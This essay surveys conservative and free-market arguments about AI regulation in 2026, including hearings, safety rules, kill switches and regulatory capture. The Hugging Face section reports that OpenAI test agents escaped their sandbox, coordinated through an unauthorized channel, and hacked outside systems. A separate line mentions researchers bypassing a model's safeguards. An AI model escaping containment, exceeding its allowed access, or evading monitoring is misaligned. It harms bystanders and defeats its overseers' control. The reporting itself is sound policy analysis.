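# Conservative Free-Market Positions on AI Regulation: Markets, Hearings, Safety Rules and Emergency Shutdown

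## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Conservative free-market positions on AI regulation are the views that American conservatives, classical liberals and libertarians hold on whether and how government should constrain the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They tend to think that competition serves the public better than government direction, but they disagree about how far that settles the question for AI. Some expect customers, rivals, insurers and courts to discipline the companies well enough. Others want the federal government to act only against a few very large dangers. A populist wing distrusts the technology companies and wants rules for them.

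Events in 2026 sharpened the disagreement. In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for more government oversight, and President Donald Trump rejected the idea. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027.

### Frontier AI and three roles for government

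Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier model is an ordinary one a year or two later. Frontier models in December 2026 could solve complex, multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Legislators need a more precise definition, and one option is to set a computing threshold. The House FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

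The argument is over three things that government might do about such models. The mildest is a congressional hearing. A committee can summon executives, subpoena documents and put the answers on the public record, but it cannot by itself order a company to change anything. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

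Safety requirements go further by binding a company before anything has gone wrong. They include duties to test its models, meet a federal standard, admit outside auditors and report accidents.

Emergency shutdown covers both the technical ability to turn off a running system that has become dangerous, known as a kill switch, and the legal power to order a company to use it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed in September that developers be required to have a kill switch. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A conservative can support Kennedy's proposal without trusting any official with the power in the Lieu–Moran bill. The three roles involve such different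 amounts of coercion that an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for open-source AI. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was internally testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task through many steps without a person approving each one, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. The agents got out of the environment meant to isolate them and, from about 11 July, entered Hugging Face's systems.

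Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the intrusion to its agents the next day. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July. The scale of the intrusion became known in August. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents obtained credentials and what OpenAI describes as limited private data. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

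Two investigations reported on 26 August. OpenAI conducted one itself, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked its understanding of events. For the other, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study dangerous behavior in AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. For the weeks before and after, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

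OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) as of security, and that the behavior behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and accepts that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

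Free-market readers can interpret the same facts in two ways. The company found the fault, published it and promised repairs without a regulator. Yet the victims were bystanders, and the company responsible had the evidence for weeks. Which interpretation they prefer depends a good deal on three ideas from twentieth-century economics.

### Externality

An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on people who are not party to it. Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist whose writing shaped modern American conservatism, called it a neighborhood effect. *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) gives the example of a man who pollutes a stream, forcing his neighbors to trade good water for bad. They might accept the trade at some price, but acting individually they cannot avoid it or make him pay.

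Friedman's case for government action depends on the inability to charge the people who benefit. He thinks a city park may justify government action, because the benefit spills onto every surrounding house and nobody could collect from them all. He thinks Yellowstone does not, because it has few entrances and a private owner could put a toll gate at each. The same test applies to harms, so an AI system that injures strangers meets it only if they cannot recover compensation.

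By that standard, the Hugging Face breach looks less like Friedman's stream than one might expect. The main victim was a company with lawyers, and the one party responsible admitted its part within days. The agents also got into other outside systems, including a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, but OpenAI traced that intrusion to its agents as well. A lawsuit could in principle deal with this kind of harm. The breach would resemble the stream if the damage were spread thinly over millions of people or if nobody could trace it. A lawsuit would also fall short if the harm exceeded the company's assets, because no court could make it repay the full amount. Much of the conservative disagreement over catastrophic risk is about how likely these three cases are.

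Friedman himself was wary of the concept of neighborhood effects. He complained that people had used it to justify "almost every conceivable intervention", and he argued that it also counts against intervention, because officials cannot measure spillovers any better than neighbors can and their own measures have harmful spillovers. He added that every intervention threatens freedom, and that this threat is itself a neighborhood effect.

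In a less often quoted passage of the chapter, Friedman treats national defense as indivisible, because he and his neighbor cannot have different amounts of it, so it has to be decided through politics. Protection against an AI-enabled attack on the power grid is arguably indivisible in the same way, though Friedman warns that each new question settled for everyone through politics strains social cohesion a little more.

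### The knowledge problem

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek supplied the second idea in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about how a society can make good use of knowledge that no single person has in full. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts are local, change quickly and get lost in statistics, so a central board can never have them in time. Prices can help people respond to these facts without a central board. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of users economize on tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

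Free-market writers now call this the knowledge problem and apply it well beyond socialist planning. *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, uses it to argue against industrial policy and even a handful of tariffs. On this view, anyone who proposes an intervention must explain how an official will get the information that the market already reflects.

Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge has force against some AI rules and much less against others. It applies directly to an agency that tried to decide how hospitals, shops and schools should use AI. But Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he noted that somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether a particular model can help an amateur build a weapon is closer to a scientific question than to the kind a shipper answers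 from local knowledge. Knowledge can also be dispersed within a firm. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the unauthorized channel, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the channel existed.

A regulator would still have to get most of the information it needs from the companies it regulates, which leads to the third idea.

### Regulatory capture

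Regulatory capture is the tendency of regulation to serve the established firms it was meant to restrain. The standard source is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler, a colleague of Friedman's at Chicago, held that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the rules then work mainly to its advantage.

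George Stigler asks why an industry with political influence would seek rules when it could seek money. He answers that money attracts newcomers, who then share it, whereas a rule can keep newcomers out. He notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also offers a statistical test. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He fitted an equation to the limits and found they were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railroad hauls were long (so trucks competed less) and where the roads were good. The equation accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana had cruder rules, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck serving a single railroad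 station but only 7,000 on one serving two or more, which could compete with the trains.

In 2026 the dispute became an argument about motives. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump's allies among technology investors see the safety alarms as a ploy by the dominant AI companies to lock in favorable rules. Stigler's article gives them a reason to ask who benefits, but it does not show that a given safety rule is useless. His cases mostly concern prices, quotas and entry, and he admits that some regulations are onerous, though he thinks these are exceptional. He also found that politics can favor small firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

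*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes the less absolute view of Sam Peltzman, an economist who returned to Stigler's article decades later. A safety rule can do good on balance and still favor some companies over others. Drug approval protects patients, but its cost burdens small innovators more than large companies. Many smaller banks disappeared after the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which were meant to make banking safer. Peltzman's view seems more useful for AI, because it lets a person support a rule while objecting to how it distributes the burden.

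### When Friedman and Hayek accept state action

Both men called themselves liberals in the older sense, as defenders of individual liberty and limited government, but neither opposed all government action. "The consistent liberal is not an anarchist," Friedman wrote. In his account, government makes the rules and acts as umpire. It defines property, enforces contracts and promotes competition, and it may act on neighborhood effects that people widely regard as important enough to justify intervention.

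Hayek accepted more regulation than his reputation suggests. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he rejects "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude" and writes that "in no system that could be rationally defended would the state just do nothing". He objects to controls on prices and quantities, because prices then stop carrying information, but he accepts some limits on methods of production. He thinks a government can ban certain poisons, require precautions in using them or cap working hours without destroying competition. Where the price system cannot make an owner pay for the damage he does, as with factory smoke, Hayek says that "we must find some substitute".

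Taken together, the two books yield four tests for any proposed rule:

1. The harm falls on people who can neither avoid it nor make the responsible party pay.
2. The rule binds all potential producers equally and leaves entry open to newcomers.
3. The rule governs how firms produce and does not serve as an indirect control on prices or quantities.
4. The gains exceed the costs, with the threat to freedom counted among the costs.

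The first test comes from both Hayek and Friedman, and the next two come from Hayek. The fourth combines Hayek's comparison of gains with social costs and Friedman's insistence on counting lost freedom as a liability. Friedman adds that this loss matters more when government is already large, which is why he thought earlier liberals had been right to accept interventions he would refuse.

The tests separate the proposals now in circulation. A permanent ban on the most advanced systems, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed, limits quantity and so fails the third test. A duty to check models for dangerous abilities passes it because, like a precaution with poisons, it limits method. The second test is harder to apply to a rule that starts at a computing threshold. Such a rule treats firms unequally by exempting small developers, but it also spares the newcomers whom Hayek and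 Stigler wanted to protect. People who disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of catastrophe will not agree on the balance that the fourth test requires. Friedman expected such disagreement, since he thought anyone could judge these balances "only very approximately".

Regulation can also continue after the reason for it is gone. Friedman's example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to protect the public from railroads but which ended up protecting railroads from competition with trucks.

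### The groups

Conservatives were already arguing about the state's role in the economy before the breach. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The Right Way Forward* gathered essays from the main right-wing think tanks. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute called the Republican Party's turn to protectionism a detour, while Peter St. Onge of the Heritage Foundation defended Trump's tariffs as a way to increase economic freedom. James Capretta of the American Enterprise Institute described the administration's deals with drug companies as state capitalism. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, wrote that AI "must serve human flourishing".

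The participants in the AI dispute fall roughly into four groups. The libertarian and free-market institutes start from permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and harms dealt with when they appear. The word "conservative" fits some of them badly, since Cato and the magazine *Reason* call themselves libertarian.

More interventionist classical liberals share those premises but accept a narrow federal role because they think a few dangers resemble Friedman's examples of a polluted stream or national defense. The closest Senate proposal to this position is a plan that John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader in 2026, has been working on with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Thune argues that Congress can guard against the most serious threats without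 harming America's position in the AI race.

Populists and social conservatives do not presume that market outcomes are good. Hawley is the most prominent of them in Congress. His reasons for acting include concern for workers, children online and communities near data centers, and he has said that government must also make sure that frontier models "are not going to blow up the internet and/or the world". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke in September at the same Washington event on AI as Sanders, who is at the opposite end of American politics.

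The Trump administration forms a separate group. Basu summarizes its doctrine as build faster, regulate less and beat China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, tells companies that fear the pace of development to slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agrees that they can police themselves and adds that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

Some opponents of regulation have still intervened in companies' decisions. When Jensen Huang resigned in November as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors to take him back. The directors reinstated him within 11 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A strict follower of Hayek would find this pressure at least as troubling as a testing rule.

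### Washington in December 2026

In September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail the technology needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", a version of the argument that existing law is enough. He has since signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies. He does not oppose all AI legislation. A White House framework published in March asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship, but AP's list of its aims does not include frontier safety.

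Democrats took control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will therefore run the committees and decide which hearings take place and which bills reach a vote. Public opinion is on their side on at least one point, since 64 percent of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. But they have not agreed on a bill or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

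The larger obstacle is the veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber to override, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if united, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, and four of those senators just to end a filibuster. Whether Congress can legislate on AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029 therefore depends on how many conservatives come to accept some federal action. A few have already moved in that direction. Moran is one of three chairs of a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety and innovation. But Jay Obernolte of California, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, had not signed on to the stricter version that his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, was drafting in November.

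## The case for leaving AI to markets and existing law

A Republican who wants to vote against a federal AI law can draw on a well-developed case, which Adam Thierer has probably done more than anyone to build. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long advocated permissionless innovation. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his view that permissionless innovation should be the default, that only a concrete, near-term threat should override it, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. Companies could then sell a product without first showing that it is safe, and legislators who wanted a new rule would have to show that the existing ones fail.

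Thierer (2025) argued in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee that Europe regulates first and treats entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent, while Americans try things first. He credits American leadership in digital commerce to bipartisan decisions in the 1990s that kept the internet free of a licensing regime. He also thinks existing law already applies to AI, citing the Massachusetts attorney general, whose office advised in 2024 that state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI systems as they would to anything else. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, takes a similar position in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), supporting new rules from Congress only where someone has demonstrated that existing law falls short.

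The exception for concrete, near-term threats has mattered more since the Hugging Face breach, but Thierer does not think the breach justifies a government-mandated kill switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, published about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, he describes a system that received an instruction, carried it out and found software vulnerabilities in the process. That was a fair reading of what OpenAI had disclosed by then, but it fits less well with what the investigators reported in late August.

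Still, one incident cannot settle what the default should be, and free-market writers have broader reasons for theirs.

### What officials can know

The fullest application of Hayek's argument to AI is *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, published in The Daily Economy, an online magazine of the American Institute for Economic Research. The article responds to reports in early December 2025 that Trump would replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. It argues that no federal agency could match the information AI companies already get from their users, who send billions of queries and millions of corrections. It adds that when a product misleads or harms someone, the company patches it, withdraws the feature or loses customers, a process the article calls regulation by consent.

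The Daily Economy article draws on the economic historian Robert Higgs as well as Hayek. Higgs asked why private investment stayed so low in the late 1930s even as the Depression eased. He blamed "regime uncertainty," meaning that owners held back because they no longer trusted the rules on property, contracts and earnings to stay the same. The article argues that AI developers face the same problem, with the European Union, China, Congress and the states all proposing or imposing different rules. It also argues that officials err toward caution because nobody blames them for start-ups that never launch or medical discoveries that come late.

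Some Republicans in Congress argue for leaving AI to markets on the grounds that they do not understand the subject well enough. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, quotes Ralph Norman of South Carolina calling it "too complex a subject" when asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida doubts that Congress has the expertise to direct an emerging technology, though he also wants AI to have a kill switch.

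The argument from user feedback works best for faults that users can see. Lawyers complain when a chatbot invents legal citations. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test. They had no customers who could complain or leave, and the first outsiders to learn of the problem were the people whose systems the agents had entered. The billions of queries in the Daily Economy article provide no information about a model that the public has not yet used. The company and whoever it gives access are the ones who know about that kind of danger.

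In his testimony, Thierer uses the knowledge argument against the states, not Washington. He says state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials can draw on, so he wants federal bodies to oversee the safety and security of frontier models. A legislator who accepts this can no longer claim that government cannot know enough to be useful.

In *Radical Optionality*, the most careful reply, Winter and Bullock (2026) concede a good deal to Hayek. They agree that governments predict technology badly, citing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate the future of home taping and became mostly obsolete almost at once, when people began using personal computers instead. They oppose detailed rules for now, but want government to hire experts, secure access to information and acquire flexible legal powers so that it can regulate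 competently if a serious danger appears.

They compare AI to nuclear technology. They think libertarian complaints about the overregulation of nuclear power have held up, but hardly anyone believes that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI acquires military uses on a comparable scale, government will certainly step in, and it will do so clumsily if it hasn't prepared. Building institutions takes years, so waiting until the danger is obvious means starting too late.

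The Daily Economy article accepts more of this than its tone suggests. It says governments successfully regulated nuclear weapons for three-quarters of a century, and it criticizes only the regulation of nuclear power. The remaining dispute is whether frontier AI will come to resemble nuclear weapons or nuclear power.

Free-market readers also have a reasonable objection to the remedy. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation because they assume AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years. Anyone who doubts that assumption has little reason to support the spending. And an agency with staff, data and standby powers tends to find uses for them, as Friedman observed of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

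In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around its safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, under an agreement that Anthropic and the government negotiated privately. The government had published no criteria and disclosed no specific threat. Ten days before the order, Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models.

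When the White House stopped Anthropic from widening access to an earlier model, the blogger thezvi had already argued in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that officials who refuse to prepare and reject orderly rules end up improvising and making worse decisions in a crisis. Thierer also condemned the June order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that he and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, argued that even people who disagree with Anthropic about regulation should object to the escalation.

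Both camps regard the June order as a failure. Winter and Bullock's side thinks it shows the harm an unprepared government can do, while a libertarian is more likely to think it shows that officials will abuse whatever power they can find. Higgs's argument does not favor either side as clearly as the Daily Economy article implies, because an investor deterred by unpredictable rules may prefer a clear statute to a ninety-minute order.

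### The false baseline of safety

Thierer's second argument is that a rule can weaken companies' incentives to improve safety. In the Reason interview, he warns that a federal requirement can become the lowest common standard, which companies try to meet but not exceed. He calls the result "a sort of false baseline of safety", and argues that companies would otherwise have competed to be safer.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas and a fellow at Cato, describes a related danger in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026). He draws on the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that courts and regulators treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones. A safer product can then lose to a more dangerous one that reached the market first. Similarly, a rule written around current AI training methods could discourage a developer from trying a method that would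 make its models easier to control.

Reason cites commercial drones as an example. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork in pursuit of the highest standard of safety, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that drones can deliver blood to remote villages in Africa but that such deliveries are illegal in America.

Part of this holds up. *Deadly Drones?* (Calandrillo, Oh and Webb, 2020), a paper from a law school, also found the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regime excessive and argued that many of its rules did not address airspace safety, which was their purpose. The blood example is out of date, however, because the FAA has approved some delivery companies, including Zipline, which became known for flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda.

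The comparison also leaves out the middle option of a working permit process. On a podcast by the venture capital firm a16z, recorded while the FAA was still granting case-by-case exemptions, a guest named Eli recalled that Britain and France had been well ahead of the United States in commercial drones. Those governments either allowed the flights or had "a process by which you can be a commercial operator". Hundreds of companies were operating there while some American firms were moving their sales and research abroad. By this account, the United States lost ground because it had a near-ban with no ordinary way to get permission, while countries with a permit process did better.

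That makes drones good evidence against a moratorium on AI, or against a licensing office that takes years to answer. They are weaker evidence against a duty to test a model or to keep the ability to switch it off, because a company can meet that duty while it continues selling. They are not really evidence for Thierer's "false baseline" claim, that companies meet a minimum standard and grow complacent, because American drone companies could not get started.

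Cars are a more relevant comparison, and R Street's writing on them is less absolute. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that safety advocates were wrong to treat the old rules as an adequate baseline, and that delay in adopting self-driving cars leads to more deaths. Yet it grants that some federal rules, including those on seat belts and bumpers, reduced deaths. Minimum standards can improve the worst performers even without affecting the best.

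The false-baseline argument also assumes that AI companies would compete on safety if government left them alone. Frazier acknowledges that this requires buyers to know how risky each model is and to have several comparable models to choose from. He thinks large corporate customers weigh safety, and suggests that some may have been slower to adopt Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, for that reason. But in January 2026 he estimated that OpenAI held about 60 percent of the consumer market, and he says the condition of having several comparable models is "far from satisfied".

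Frazier lists a regulation, California's SB 53, among the developments that help customers tell a careful company from a careless one. The law makes frontier developers disclose certain safety information. Disclosure seems the best answer to at least part of Thierer's worry, because requiring companies to publish their results gives them something to compete on, while prescribing a test can freeze the standard.

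### Who gains from the rules

The argument that gets the most attention on the right in 2026 is that the AI executives calling for a slowdown would benefit from it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him. A column in Townhall, a conservative news site, points out that these men run companies already at the frontier, with the data centers, lawyers and political access to survive complicated rules. It argues that if everyone must slow down, pay for outside audits and seek federal approval, these companies will keep their lead and the next challenger will run out of money. Thierer made the same point about small firms in his testimony, borrowing the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful".

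Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a 13 September post by David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly, so they can slow down today if their unreleased models frighten them. He argued that they already have reason to, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. In his view, slowing down would earn them goodwill for a later conversation about regulation, but insisting on their preferred rules first would show the public that they were seeking regulatory capture. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican who once worked as a research scientist, made much the same argument to Fox News Digital.

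The suspicion stems partly from 2023, when Altman asked a Senate hearing for federal licensing of advanced models. According to the Daily Economy article, the head of Stability AI, a smaller developer, warned that this would entrench the incumbents, and the founder of Hugging Face compared it to requiring a license to write code. Altman's later conduct makes his motive less clear. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes a notable shift by the time he testified again in 2025, when senators cared more about beating China than about rules. If he had wanted protection from competitors all along, he was willing to drop the subject once senators' priorities changed.

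Some critics also distrust the outside evaluators. Sacks calls METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary written after Amodei published detailed proposals on 30 November, describes AI safety as a small world of shared funding and personal relationships, so that mandatory outside evaluation would give Anthropic's associates power over its competitors. It notes that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about 1.5 trillion dollars. These ties are a fair reason to demand strict conflict-of-interest rules, but they do not show that any particular evaluation was wrong.

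The capture argument is easy to test because the bills state whom they cover. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, shares the suspicion of capture but concedes that under the FRONTIER Act "a garage lab does not walk into a federal licensing board on day one." The act's heaviest duty is to hire licensed outside organizations that continually assess whether a company's safety plan is good enough. This duty applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers below that line must publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.

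The largest companies would bear most of the burden, which weakens the claim that the rules would crush start-ups while sparing them. The newsletter instead objects that assessors could be scarce. It imagines a city that requires every bridge to pass inspection but has only three qualified inspectors and nine-month waits, a shortage that would work like a ban. The bill's sponsors foresaw some of this, and the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the assessor market's capacity, independence and openness. Whether enough competent assessors would appear in time is uncertain and cannot be determined from the bill.

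Lobbying gives the capture argument more support. The newsletter cites reports in the Washington Examiner that OpenAI's lobbyists are backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. Stigler would predict this, although a company can also prefer one federal rulebook to many state ones without wanting to exclude competitors. The opponents have interests too. Three of the papers that Thierer's testimony relies on come from a16z, an investor in technology companies, and Jensen Huang, who has voiced concern about government overreach, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Rejecting arguments because of their proponents' interests would rule out most of those made in this debate.

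A slowdown's effect on rivals depends on its design. The Townhall columnist is partly right, since a limit that slows every company at the same rate does preserve the leader's advantage, but a limit on only the most powerful models lets companies that are behind catch up. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That would presumably affect the leading companies first. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, which counts somewhat in its favor by Sacks's own test.

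The regulatory capture objection is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run a copy that the developer cannot recall. The Lieu–Moran bill would require developers of powerful AI to keep a kill switch, which they could not guarantee for those copies. Without an exception, this requirement would favor companies that keep their models on their own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, while open-weight competitors would have to change how they do business.

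The capture argument has an internal problem over how competitive the AI industry is. The article that reproduces Sacks's post describes AI as among the most competitive sectors in America, a few paragraphs after quoting him on the duopoly. If competition is fierce, customers and rivals can discipline the leading companies, and there is less need for law. But if two companies control the frontier, the worry that regulation will protect incumbents concerns a position they already hold. Frazier admits that the industry tends toward concentration as long as scale decides who wins, and that having many labs at the frontier may make the worst outcomes, such as loss of control or theft of a model, more likely. He would accept that risk because he regards stagnation under a few protected companies as certain.

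### The race with China

Thierer told Reason that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems", so burdens on American developers could leave them behind. His testimony describes an AI Cold War in which America harms itself with a patchwork of state rules. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, makes a similar argument in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, writing that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century.

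American AI companies are still ahead of their Chinese rivals, but by less than they would like. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, noted that two Chinese companies released capable models for anyone to use around the time of the order against Fable 5. These were Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He cautioned that this did not prove parity with Anthropic's best. By September the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points on its index of general ability. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics maker, claimed 46.3 for its new model, which it placed ahead of other open-weight systems, SiliconANGLE reported. A twelve-point difference on one index does not convert neatly into months of lead, and Xiaomi was reporting its own result.

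If the lead is modest, the harm a rule does depends on how much it delays American companies. The permanent ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forfeit the race if China did not adopt one too. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman call it one of the most radical proposals in American legislative history. But it is hard to see how annual audits of a few very rich companies would erase anything like a twelve-point lead. The administration, which often talks about beating China, was itself responsible for the most abrupt interruption of an American frontier model in 2026.

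The Daily Economy article lists China's rules on generative AI among the burdens on innovators, since they require adherence to state ideology. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American developers under this censorship, so the record does not show that China succeeds by leaving its AI companies alone. It suggests that the kind of rule matters more than whether one exists.

Thierer's point about jurisdiction is also only half true. American law binds a Chinese company that sells services to Americans, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. If dangerous abilities arrive in that form from abroad, limits on American developers will not keep them out, and investing in defense may be better. Krikorian reports that Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with help from one of Anthropic's restricted models.

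Amodei also uses the China argument. He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he still proposes slowing down. He wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments where they can. Sacks thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. Twelve days after he wrote that, following a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. That was more than many China hawks expected, but a channel for reporting accidents does not limit what either country builds, so supporters of American restraint still have to assume that China may not reciprocate.

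### The government role these writers accept

Few of these writers want government to do nothing. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, came close when he said he did not believe Congress should pass any AI-related regulations, according to The Blaze's *The right approach to AI policy*. According to the same article, even staunch libertarians favor filling gaps in the law.

Thierer's list is the longest. He wants Congress to override state regulation of frontier models and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversee the models' safety and security, with more authority and money if they need it. He is open to new federal transparency requirements and tailored liability rules if they pass a strict cost-benefit test. States would keep their general laws against harmful uses of AI and could govern its use in their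 own schools, police forces and elections.

The Daily Economy article allows government a smaller role. It accepts government action when someone uses AI as a weapon of war or modifies it for crime, and it would leave novel harms to the civil courts. It argues that Congress should stop the states from restricting AI without giving federal agencies new powers over it. Frazier, by contrast, would spend public money to promote competition, through open government datasets, shared research into controlling AI systems and publicly funded computing for start-ups. Friedman might have questioned whether any neighborhood effect justifies the publicly funded computing.

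Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee in 2026, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office for temporary, renewable waivers from federal regulations that hold them back, if they explain how they would manage the risks. The bill follows from the knowledge argument. If nobody can tell in advance which old rules still make sense, the government should suspend some and observe the results. From the left, the Center for American Progress objects in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* that the bill creates an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation.

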